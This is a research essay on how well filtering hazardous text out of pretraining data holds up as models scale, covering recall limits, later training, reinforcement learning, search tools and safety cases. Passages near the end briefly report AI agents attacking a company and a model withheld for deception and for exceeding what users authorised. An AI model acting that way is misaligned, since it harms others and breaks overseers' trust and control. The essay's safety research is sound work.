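With 99% recall, a model trained on the 30-trillion-token corpus sees as many hazardous documents as an unfiltered corpus of 300 billion tokens would contain. It should therefore know at least as much about the hazard as an unfiltered model trained on those 300 billion tokens, since it is larger and has trained on far more text about everything else. In compute-optimal training, a hundredth of the tokens goes with a hundredth of the parameters and a ten-thousandth of the compute. The compute slowdown from this filter therefore shouldn't exceed 10,000. In general,

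slowdown ≤ 1 / (1 − recall)²,

which is 400 at 95% recall and 2,500 at 98%.

This limit is an inference that nobody has tested directly. It assumes that the documents the filter misses are a fair sample of the hazardous ones, and that the additional harmless text doesn't stop the model from learning from them. The second assumption is less certain, because a model can fail to learn facts that make up too small a share of its training data. But the experiments on rare facts suggested that a model 100 times larger can learn facts roughly 200 times rarer, which would more than offset a hundredfold dilution.

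If the limit holds, the slowdown can't keep growing with scale unless recall improves. Extending the trend for Rathi and Radford's document filter to Grok 4's estimated compute gave slowdowns from 120-fold to 34,000-fold, depending on the slopes used. The filter's F1 score was 0.94. If its recall was also about 94%, the limit is about 280-fold, which rules out most of that range. Even a filter with 99% recall would let a model trained with Grok 4's compute learn at least as much about the hazard as an unfiltered 20-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens.

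The limit doesn't apply to token filters. If Rathi and Radford's token filter had a recall of about 89%, the formula would allow only about an 80-fold slowdown, but they measured a slowdown in the thousands. Part of the gap may come from measuring the slowdown with loss, which can exaggerate the effect of token filtering. The scattered tokens that a filter misses probably also teach a model much less than whole documents do.

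### Experiments with deliberate errors

To find out how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped some at random, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless tokens counted as medical. They trained a series of models at each flip rate, with up to 521M parameters. If a share *a* of the labels was right at first and they flipped a share *r*, the share that was wrong afterwards is

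a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r).

The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens, so the error rate started at 11%. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises it to about 19%. Small increases from a low error rate made filtering much less effective, while increases from an already high rate did little further harm.

The reported relation is a power law, which means that each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%. The experiment has no runs with error rates below 11%, where a developer of a hazard filter would hope to be. If the same relation held there, each halving of the error rate would still increase the slowdown considerably, and a filter that missed 1% of the hazardous text would be clearly worse than one that missed 0.5%.

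Random flips are an artificial kind of mistake. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on coarser labels, giving every token the label of its sentence or document. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than the original, but they also scaled worse. The effect is small and was measured in models of at most 521M parameters, but it is some of the most direct evidence that the gap between a less accurate filter and a more accurate one widens as models grow.

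A developer can make up for some missed text by lowering the classifier's threshold, though this somewhat harms the retain domain. Rathi and Radford conclude from their low-threshold filters that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough compute. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not of a deliberately damaged one. A lower threshold catches text that the classifier scored as slightly suspicious, but it can't catch text that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

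Raising recall in this way can also weaken a model on neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained 254M-parameter models on Wikipedia and removed either the biology articles alone or those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. The wider filter raised the slowdown on biology only from about 20-fold to 25-fold, but raised it on the three neighbouring subjects from about 1.1-fold to 3-fold. The small effect on biology is surprising if the neighbouring articles contained much of the leftover biology.

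Roland and colleagues tested a filter that misses far more by hiding the subject labels of half the training data, so the filter removed specialist papers and code only from the other half. In models with 400M parameters, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, a slowdown of less than 1.2 times. When the filter had every label, the ratio in 200M models was probably between 0.6 and 0.7, so removing half of this text seems to have had somewhat less than half the effect of removing all of it.

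Going by the proportions used in the rest of the project, the 400M model still trained on about 10 million tokens from each removed subject, roughly as many as an unfiltered 200M model. Doubling the corpus had therefore cancelled out the effect of a filter with 50% recall on the amount of this text that reached the model. Roland and colleagues ran this test at only one size, so it can't show whether half-filtered models catch up or fall behind with scale.

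With the same incomplete labels, one of the team's methods with switchable add-ons reached a ratio of 0.60. Roland and colleagues suggest that once an add-on has specialised in a subject through labelled text, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same add-on. Switching it off then removes much of what the model learned from the missed text.

Shilov and colleagues tested a similar method at different model sizes. They trained models of 8M to 64M parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to forget. The method reserves a small part of the network for text labelled as Spanish and deletes that part after training. They used a measure called leakage to estimate how much Spanish the rest of the model had learned from unlabelled stories. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, divided by the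 number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. One model trained with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%.

The other method's leakage fell steadily as the models grew, which is a reason to consider that method. The trend isn't evidence that filters work better on larger models, because a filter's leakage is 100% by definition: a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. The experiment's result for filters is less encouraging, because the loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

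Spanish made up about 60% of the original corpus, so even a filter that missed only 1% of it left about 7 million tokens. Every Spanish story also helps teach the same language. The speed of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how a model would learn from a few hundred hazardous documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### When the gap could start to close

None of these experiments found a filter whose effect shrank as models grew. The gap Rathi and Radford measured was still widening at 1.8B parameters, even though their document filter left a lot of medical text in the corpus.

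A simple calculation shows how this could continue for a while and then reverse. Suppose a fact appears in 10 hazardous documents in the 500-billion-token corpus and in 600 in the 30-trillion-token corpus, and the filter has a 1% chance of missing each document, independently of the others. The table gives the probability that a model learns the fact, depending on how many documents it needs.

| Documents needed | Small corpus, no filter | Small corpus, filtered | Large corpus, no filter | Large corpus, filtered |
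|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 100% | almost 0% | 100% | 72% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% | almost 0% |

If a model needs 20 documents, the filter has no visible effect in the small run but works almost perfectly in the large one. If it needs only one, the filter works well in the small run but hardly at all in the large one.

In this calculation, filtering matters for a fact only over a limited range of corpus sizes. The range starts when the whole corpus contains enough documents for a model to learn the fact, and it ends when the documents the filter missed are enough on their own. With 99% recall, the corpus is about 100 times larger at the end of the range than at the start. As models and corpora grow, rare facts enter this range and common facts leave it. The gap for the whole subject widens as long as more facts are entering than leaving, and it narrows once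 most of them have left. Small runs might only ever show the widening.

Rathi and Radford warn of this reversal, which they call "U-shaped" scaling, and recommend experiments beyond 7B parameters. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as a precedent. It trained on English documents that only occasionally included a few words or sentences of French, yet researchers could still get some basic French out of it. Rathi and Radford think filtering would be worth doing even after a reversal, because they expect advanced models to reason at length about a dangerous task before answering, which would give other safeguards more text to check.

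Glarou and Jaggi found a hint that the gap doesn't always widen. They measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions in models from 113M to 1.03B parameters. Their document filter removed the documents that scored highest for medical content, which made up a fifth of the corpus's tokens. The resulting increase in loss showed no clear trend with model size: it was 1.39 in the smallest model, 1.24 and 1.37 in the next two, and 1.27 in the largest. With token filtering, the increase grew from 2.39 at 113M to 2.61 at 521M. It was 3.04 at 1.03B, but that model had a stricter filter.

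This result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because a constant difference in loss can occur alongside a growing compute slowdown. But we might also expect this result if larger models learned more from the medical documents the coarser filter missed. It could also reflect noise, or how this kind of loss changes with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much PubMed text a filtered model needs in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. After document filtering, the smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens. The largest needed about 100,000, roughly the length of 20 papers, even though it had a lower loss to match. But fine-tuning presents the documents together at the end of training, whereas the documents a filter misses are scattered throughout pretraining. Some of the improvement probably also came from learning how PubMed articles are written, which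 would lower the loss without adding much medical knowledge.

How soon a reversal might come probably depends on how much text a model needs to learn the capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. That would make sense if a few missed documents can teach a narrow behaviour but not a whole science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question how much data a model needs to learn a dangerous capability and how that amount changes with scale.

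### How a reversal would show up

The most direct evidence would be a series of paired runs, all using the same filter, in which the compute slowdown stops growing and then falls as models grow. A shrinking difference in test scores wouldn't be enough, since that can happen even when the slowdown is constant. The filter would need realistic recall, so that it missed some documents the models could learn from.

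A third run at each size, with as little hazardous text as possible, would help explain any change. If the gap kept widening for this near-perfect filter but narrowed for the ordinary one, the documents the ordinary filter missed would be the likely cause. If both gaps narrowed, the larger models might be inferring the hazardous material from harmless text. Something similar happens in image generation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced some unsafe images when their training data contained no images that the filter had labelled unsafe, and that using a different filter didn't change this.

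Researchers could look for early signs without training very large models. They could start with a corpus that has almost no hazardous text, add back 10, 100 or 1,000 hazardous documents, and train models of several sizes on each version. The number of documents a filter misses grows in proportion to the corpus. If the number needed to produce a given level of knowledge stayed constant or fell as models grew, the missed documents would eventually be enough to produce it, and the trend across model sizes would suggest roughly at what scale. Shilov and colleagues have already done a version of this with very small models, training ordinary models on varying amounts of Spanish to calculate leakage, but they used it only to assess their own method.

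### Which documents get through

The arithmetic so far treats the missed documents as a random sample, as Rathi and Radford did when they flipped labels at random, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 hazardous documents explain a dangerous procedure clearly in plain language, and the rest are mostly abstracts and passing mentions. A filter with 99% recall misses 100 of the 10,000. About two of the clear explanations get through if the misses are random, but 100 get through if the misses are all clear explanations.

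A classifier trained mainly on scientific papers may rely on technical vocabulary, so it could easily miss relevant documents that lack it. Rathi and Radford point out that their own classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Some highly influential text could pass the filter because its connection to the capability is hard to see.

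Random errors in token labels are especially unrealistic. If one medical token in five gets past the filter at random, the chance that all 20 crucial tokens of a protocol get through is practically zero. But a classifier that misses a fifth of the medical text in whole passages would leave a fifth of the protocols complete. The flipping experiment could therefore greatly understate the damage from real mistakes.

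The number of hazardous documents a filter misses could overstate how much a model learns from them. Classifiers tend to make most of their mistakes on borderline documents, and a page that barely mentions a pathogen may teach a model almost nothing. Overall recall doesn't show whether the missed documents are mostly borderline or more informative. To test how much this matters, a developer could exempt one kind of document, such as lecture transcripts, from an otherwise strict filter, then compare the resulting model with one whose filter missed the same number of hazardous documents at random. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the choice of missed documents matters more in larger models.

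## What else differs between a proxy and a frontier model?

Even a developer who knew exactly which documents a filter missed could misjudge the target model, because most paired runs compare base models that have only been pretrained and that answer from memory. A frontier model usually goes through several more stages of training, and people use it with search tools and long documents. It may also train on far more text per parameter, and the labels for its filter may come from a model no more capable than it is. Most of these differences make proxy results underestimate how much the target will know about the hazard despite the filter.

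### Training past the compute-optimal point

Developers also pay to run the finished model, so training a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal can cost less overall. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter, while Rathi and Radford's models trained on about 20 per parameter. For the same model size and filter recall, the longer run includes nearly 30 times as many hazardous documents that the filter missed. A developer who runs out of new text and makes four passes over the corpus also trains the model on each missed document four times.

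*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing examples of one linguistic pattern made a large difference only to models trained on few tokens. The researchers suspect that the pattern is easy to learn and that their filter missed some examples.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found instead that the gap widened with training. They trained models on chess games, web text and other sequences, but kept only a fraction f of the training signal for one skill, such as getting a king out of check. The models still read the other examples of the skill without learning to predict them, as in loss masking. The researchers then compared models with equal background loss, which is the loss on everything except the withheld examples. If a fully trained model gives the right answer odds of o, a model with less signal gives it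 odds of about

o × (f + τ) / (1 + τ),

where τ is how much the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, relative to the skill's own examples.

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as the models improved. By the formula, a model that kept 3% of the signal would drop from 16% of the full model's odds to 4.4%. The ratio of the odds can't fall below f (here 3%), so the effect of an imperfect filter levels off. The measurements are consistent with this: over the same range of background loss, the gap in log odds grew by only 0.22 for models that kept 30% of the signal, compared with 1.39 for models that kept none.

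Once the ratio settles near f, the filtered model improves in step with the unfiltered one. Suppose f is 3%. When the unfiltered model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the filtered model gives it about 75%. If more training takes the unfiltered model to 99.9%, the filtered one reaches 97%. On an easy skill, a filter could therefore reduce accuracy a lot in a short run and hardly at all in a long one, which may be what happened with the linguistic pattern.

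The tests covered only non-hazardous skills. The formula worked well for king safety in chess and for a 7B model's recall of capital cities, but poorly for several other skills unless the researchers fitted it to each one.

Small runs could also be used to predict how far withholding the signal would delay a skill in larger models. For six skills in 7B models, predictions based on models of 60M to 1B parameters had an average error of only 0.058 nats of background loss. This is some of the best evidence that small runs can predict a filter's effect. But each prediction required the learning curve of a 7B model trained with the full signal for that skill, and a frontier developer who trains only the filtered model would not have this curve. The 7B models also received at least 5% of the signal for each skill, more than a good hazard filter would leave.

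### Text that comes back in later training

After the main run, developers usually train a model on a smaller mixture with more science, code and worked answers, and then on conversations. Hazardous text that returns during these stages may do more damage than at the start of the main run, because the model already has the language and background knowledge to learn from it.

Marosi and Antal trained a 7B model on web text after removing 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same background loss. When they continued training it on the unfiltered corpus, it closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. The share of its Rust programs that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, close to the unfiltered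 model's 41%.

In another experiment, researchers withheld the training signal for capital cities from a 7B model and restored it at six points in training. From the last three points, the model needed progressively fewer tokens to reach the target score: 15%, 11% and 1.8% of what a new model would need. From the earlier three, it never reached that score. Learning a scrambled list of capitals from the last point took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true list, so the model had evidently already learned something about the true capitals.

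These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the forget domain. As Marosi and Antal point out, those tokens amounted to only 0.055% of the text the models had trained on, while the Rust model's additional training was up to 13% of its total. A late training stage can easily be larger than 0.055%. O'Brien and colleagues' final stage, which they also filtered, was a tenth the size of their main run.

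Hazardous material can also return through text that an unfiltered model wrote or edited. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13B model trained on English text from before 1931, which in effect filters out everything written later. They found that modern transcription systems tended to insert modern facts into old documents. For later training, they built practice conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but used a current Claude model to judge the answers. An earlier 7B version wrote in listicles after this stage. Only a style returned in that case, but a model that graded biology answers for accuracy might reward facts that the filter had removed.

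The date filter also missed some documents. The 7B version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13B version had also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This is consistent with larger models learning more from what a filter misses, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Later training can also strengthen the protection from filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8B models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary questions. The model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Neither result would have appeared in a comparison of the base models alone.

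### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much a model must already know for this to work. They pretrained 100M-parameter models on arithmetic word problems, mostly set in one context. A second context was rare or absent and, when it appeared at all, was used only in two-step problems. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally.

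When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve problems in that context through reinforcement learning. At 1%, they improved greatly, even on 20-step problems.

If hazardous knowledge works similarly, two filters could look almost equally good after pretraining but very different after reinforcement learning, because only one left enough knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. The 1% threshold probably doesn't carry over to frontier models. Residual documents would be a much smaller share of a frontier corpus, but larger models can learn from smaller shares. The models in this experiment also already knew the arithmetic and only lacked practice in the second context, whereas a hazard filter removes knowledge of the subject.

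A model might also work out facts that were in none of its training documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes early experiments with fictional chatbots, in which a model fine-tuned on the fact that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German would reply in German when prompted as Pangolin.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from hints scattered across many documents. After fine-tuning on clues about an unnamed city, a model could identify it as Paris and use that to answer other questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. They did this without writing out any reasoning. But the models had already learned about Paris and biased coins, so they only had to recognise something familiar. Inferring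 an unfamiliar laboratory technique would presumably be much harder.

Marosi and Antal's chess experiments come closer to that. They trained models on games without any checks, then showed them positions with the king in check. The models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where a different move was legal in each position. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions 65% of the time, and the largest, at 163M parameters, did so 78% of the time. Models trained on ordinary games did so 93–97% of the time. Larger models therefore seem to infer more of a missing skill from the rest of the data. If so, a small proxy would overstate the filter's effect.

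Much of this inference depended on closely related examples. When the researchers withheld the training signal for other positions where a move could expose the king, their estimate of τ fell by 63%, compared with 19% and 33% for two random removals. A hazard filter that also removed neighbouring subjects might limit inference in the same way, but it would harm the retain domain more.

Chess also has a few fixed rules that govern every position, whereas a laboratory protocol may depend on a temperature or concentration that someone found by trial and error and that a model couldn't deduce from general biology. A capable model might still work out the overall approach and suggest which values to test. None of these experiments let a filtered model reason at length about what the filter had removed, so it is unclear how much a model could recover this way.

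### Search tools and documents in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. A larger model can usually make better use of a difficult document, so tests that provide no documents could miss a risk that grows with scale.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on their models trained on pre-1931 text, showing them a few Python functions and asking for new ones. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose slowly but steadily with training compute. It stayed far below the share for models trained on modern web text, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one answer, a model turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models were trained with at most about 10²² FLOP, so the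 trend is weak evidence of what a frontier model could learn from a prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may add little danger, since its user could search without it. That seems right for looking up a single fact. The argument is less convincing when the user can find a technical paper but can't understand it, because then the help comes from the model's general ability. They also suggest that a developer who controls access to a filtered model could connect it to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

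### When the labeller is no stronger than the model

In the proxy studies, the models that helped build the filters were much more capable than the models trained on the filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract the blocklist for their 6.9B models. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to label documents for models of at most 1.8B parameters. To label individual tokens, they broke the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B down into features that another model could describe in words, and kept about 600 related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. Neighbouring tokens needed to activate only one, so the label covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

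A frontier developer can't use a labeller much more capable than the model being trained if none exists. Rathi and Radford warn that such labellers become harder to find as models grow. Lacking one probably matters little for text that is obviously about weapons, but it matters more for text whose use in weapons is hard to see, since a model more capable than the labeller might learn something from a paper that was labelled harmless.

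Rathi and Radford trained a 224M-parameter classifier on labels from a 13M-parameter one to test whether it could become more accurate than its labeller. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one when the labels were for individual tokens, but consistently less accurate when they were for whole documents. They didn't pretrain models on data filtered by a classifier trained this way, so the effect on a model's knowledge is unknown.

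The larger amount of compute used to train frontier models partly offsets this problem. Running a classifier takes only about a third as much compute per parameter as training a model, so 1% of the training compute is enough to run a classifier with 3% as many parameters as the model. A 1.8B model would get a 54-million-parameter classifier, and a two-trillion-parameter model would get one with 60 billion. A proxy study that assumes a frontier developer would use the same small classifier would underestimate the filter that developer could run. We can't tell in general whether this outweighs the loss of a stronger labeller.

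### What a better small study could include

Researchers could reproduce several of these differences in small models. They could train at several ratios of tokens to parameters, although this takes a lot of compute. A 1.8B model trained on 570 tokens per parameter would need about 10²² FLOP, roughly half the compute of one 6.9B run by O'Brien and colleagues. Researchers could also put both models in a pair through the same later stages, including training on synthetic text from an unfiltered model. Using the public 6.9B models, which O'Brien and colleagues released without instruction tuning, would avoid repeating the pretraining. To imitate the smaller margin at the frontier, researchers could use a labeller weaker than the model they train and measure what the model learns.

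Reinforcement learning is only partly testable this way. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that it extended what a model could do only when the practice problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. If small models never succeed at a hazardous task, with or without the filter, reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen, which produces another floor effect.

Tests of long reasoning and of the use of difficult documents have the same limitation. Filtering out a harmless and much easier subject could show whether models tend to recover missing knowledge in these ways, and whether larger models do so more. It couldn't show how large a model must be to start recovering the hazardous knowledge itself.

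## How much weight can a safety case place on small-scale evidence?

A developer that has filtered a frontier model's training data will eventually have to persuade its executives, a regulator or the public that the model is safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Because a safety case is about one system in one context, results from a 1B-parameter proxy model count as evidence only if the developer can explain why they carry over to the target model.

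### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case uses an argument to connect evidence, such as test results, to a claim about the system. Suppose a filtered 6.9B model scored 24.4% on a four-option test of weapons-related biology, and the claim is that a filtered frontier model couldn't help anyone make a weapon. The argument has to explain why the test measures what an attacker would need, and why a model trained with 20,000 times more compute would do no better. Few people would dispute the score, and most of the disagreement about hazard filters is over this kind of argument.

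*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The best fit for a hazard filter is total inability, which means the model couldn't cause a catastrophe whatever anyone asked of it. This argument doesn't rely on refusals or monitoring, so it would still hold if an attacker got past the refusals or stole the model.

Developers already struggle to show that their strongest models lack dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, but both lacked the evidence to rule it out. A filter would help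 developers make that case only if it came with such evidence.

The methods for judging such evidence are also still at an early stage, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which adds that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

### A sample case for a filtered model

A developer planning to release a filtered frontier model through an online service might claim in its safety case that the release wouldn't meaningfully help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It might support this main claim with five narrower ones.

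| Claim | Evidence | Does it rely on proxy models? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The tests cover the main ways a model could help | Analysis by weapons specialists | No |
| B. The filter removed at least 99% of the hazardous text from every stage of training | Checks on samples of the target's own training data | No |
| C. A model trained on the remaining text can't do the hazardous tasks | Paired runs at 100M to 7B parameters, extrapolated to the target | Yes, entirely |
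| D. Later training and search tools don't restore the ability | Tests of filtered 7B models after further training and with documents in the prompt | Yes, mostly |
| E. The finished model fails the tasks even when experts try hard to make it succeed | Direct tests of the target | No |

Before training, the developer has no evidence for E, so the whole case depends on extrapolating from the proxies. Once the model exists, E can support the main claim almost by itself, with C and D as a check on it.

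The developer can test B without any proxy. If the filter catches all of 300 randomly chosen hazardous documents, its recall is at least 99% with 95% confidence, because a filter with lower recall would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. Finding those documents takes more work, because at an illustrative rate of one in a thousand, someone has to label about 300,000 documents to find 300. A language model could do most of the labelling, but the test would then leave out any hazardous documents the model failed to recognise, and the filter may well miss the same ones.

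Even if B is true, C may be false. A filter with 99% recall could still leave a model trained with Grok 4's estimated compute with at least as much knowledge of the hazard as an unfiltered 20B model. The developer can test an unfiltered model of that size. If that model can do the hazardous tasks, C is probably false, even if the trend across the proxies looks encouraging.

D is the hardest to defend for a model with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering alone and combined with circuit breaking, and none of their defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it hazardous documents to read. D is easier to defend for an online service, because a developer who keeps the weights private can restrict fine-tuning and search. But D then depends partly on those restrictions, so the safety case no longer rests purely on the model's inability.

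### Choosing a filter and starting to train

Small runs are good enough for choosing a filter. The developer has to choose before training, and a proxy that ranks four out of five pairs correctly is much better than a guess. A wrong choice also does limited damage to the safety case, which only has to show that the chosen filter is good enough, not that it is the best available. The ranking matters more if a reviewer asks why the developer rejected a stricter filter.

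The safety case for starting a training run is different, because the model can't do anything yet. The case has to address what the model might be able to do partway through training, and whether the developer would notice in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability level, so the developer can wait and test the finished model. At the Critical level, safeguards are also required during development, when small runs and partly trained versions of the model may be the only evidence.

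In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the hold followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The smaller runs tested behaviour and containment, not whether a model lacked hazardous knowledge, so they aren't a precedent for trusting a filter. They do show that a developer will sometimes delay a large run to gather small-scale evidence.

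The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. That complexity is also a reason to doubt extrapolation from small models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not release. Pretraining is over by the time reinforcement learning starts, so a safety case that relies on a pretraining filter would have to begin earlier, while the filter can still be changed.

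In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks. The sample case has this weakness, since it covers only the ways of recovering hazardous knowledge that somebody thought to test. The guidelines do call for written dissents describing how a run could go wrong. For a filtered model, a useful dissent might describe a filter whose effect grows with model size up to 7B parameters and then shrinks.

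A developer can extrapolate in steps during training by testing the partly trained model each time the compute doubles, so that each forecast only has to cover a factor of two. Getting from the 6.9B model's compute to Grok 4's would take about 14 doublings. A developer who finds a problem at the last test before the end of training has used only half the compute. These tests could still miss a late jump, because developers often save their most scientific text for the end of training.

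### Claiming that little capability remains

Small proxy runs are the weakest evidence for the most important claim at release, that the filtered model is safe. Slight differences in the fitted slopes can change the estimated size of the equivalent unfiltered model more than tenfold, and a safety case would have to show that the filtered model is safe wherever in that range the true size falls.

The consequences of wrongly predicting how well a filter will work also depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer can withdraw an online service or add safeguards to it. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, and users can remove most safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, but a developer who releases one based on an extrapolation from small runs cannot correct the mistake if the extrapolation is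 wrong.

Testing the finished model directly avoids extrapolation. The developer doesn't need an unfiltered model for comparison, because the release decision depends on what the finished model can do rather than on how much the filter changed it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* draws a similar distinction between pretraining filtering, which it lists as a safeguard within the model, and evaluations before deployment, which it describes as informing the release decision.

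A direct test can show that a model is capable of something more easily than it can show that it isn't. The testers may write poor prompts, fine-tune the model too little or give it the wrong tools, and a determined attacker may later do better. For this reason, proxy results are still useful after the direct test. Suppose they leave a 10% chance that the finished model has a dangerous capability. Experts then test it, and they would miss a real capability 20% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

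(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%.

If the developer had no proxy results and started at 50%, the same clean test would leave a 17% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the two kinds of evidence don't fail for the same reason. If the proxy study and the direct test both used only questions the model answered from memory, neither would detect a model that becomes dangerous when it can search for papers.

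The larger drawback of direct tests is that they come after the model has been pretrained. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed what the user had authorised. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the company hoped to keep the same base model and repeat the reinforcement learning. A developer that discovers its hazard filter has failed can't fix the problem this way so easily, because the unwanted knowledge is in the base model. It would have to pretrain again, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or give up the inability argument and rely on other safeguards. Having already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, it would be under heavy pressure to choose the last option.

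OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards during research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A hazard filter could fit into such a process. The safety case would rely mostly on small-scale proxies at first, and direct tests would replace them as the model nears release.

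The formal rules also focus on the large model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as Californian law defines them and models with "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, more than 400 times the compute used to train the 6.9B model. A proxy falls far outside these definitions, so its results matter only as evidence about a model they cover.

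### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't check how much a developer relied on small runs, because developers publish so little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers report no method for filtering harmful text. For Gemma, Google reports only that it used heuristics and classifiers. A description that general could cover filters that behave very differently. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on the same web pages, one list of banned words removed 2.3% of the sentences that mentioned Western men, while one toxicity classifier removed 0.11%.

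There is also little public information about filters that target weapons knowledge rather than toxic text. An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse has explained publicly why the company decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect. Broader filters gave mixed results, and making them work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools.

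In a forum discussion of this account, one of the researchers who trained the 6.9B models asked how elaborate the filter was, whether the company had replaced the filtered documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had actually run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant guessed that the company had used smaller models and perhaps less data, which is plausible given the cost of large runs.

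The size of the models in Anthropic's experiments matters because of floor effects. If the models scored only a little above chance, as Chen and colleagues' models did, the experiments provide little evidence about a frontier model. If Anthropic used models close to production size, the results are some of the most important evidence against filtering. The objection about tools holds either way, since a filter can't remove what a model looks up.

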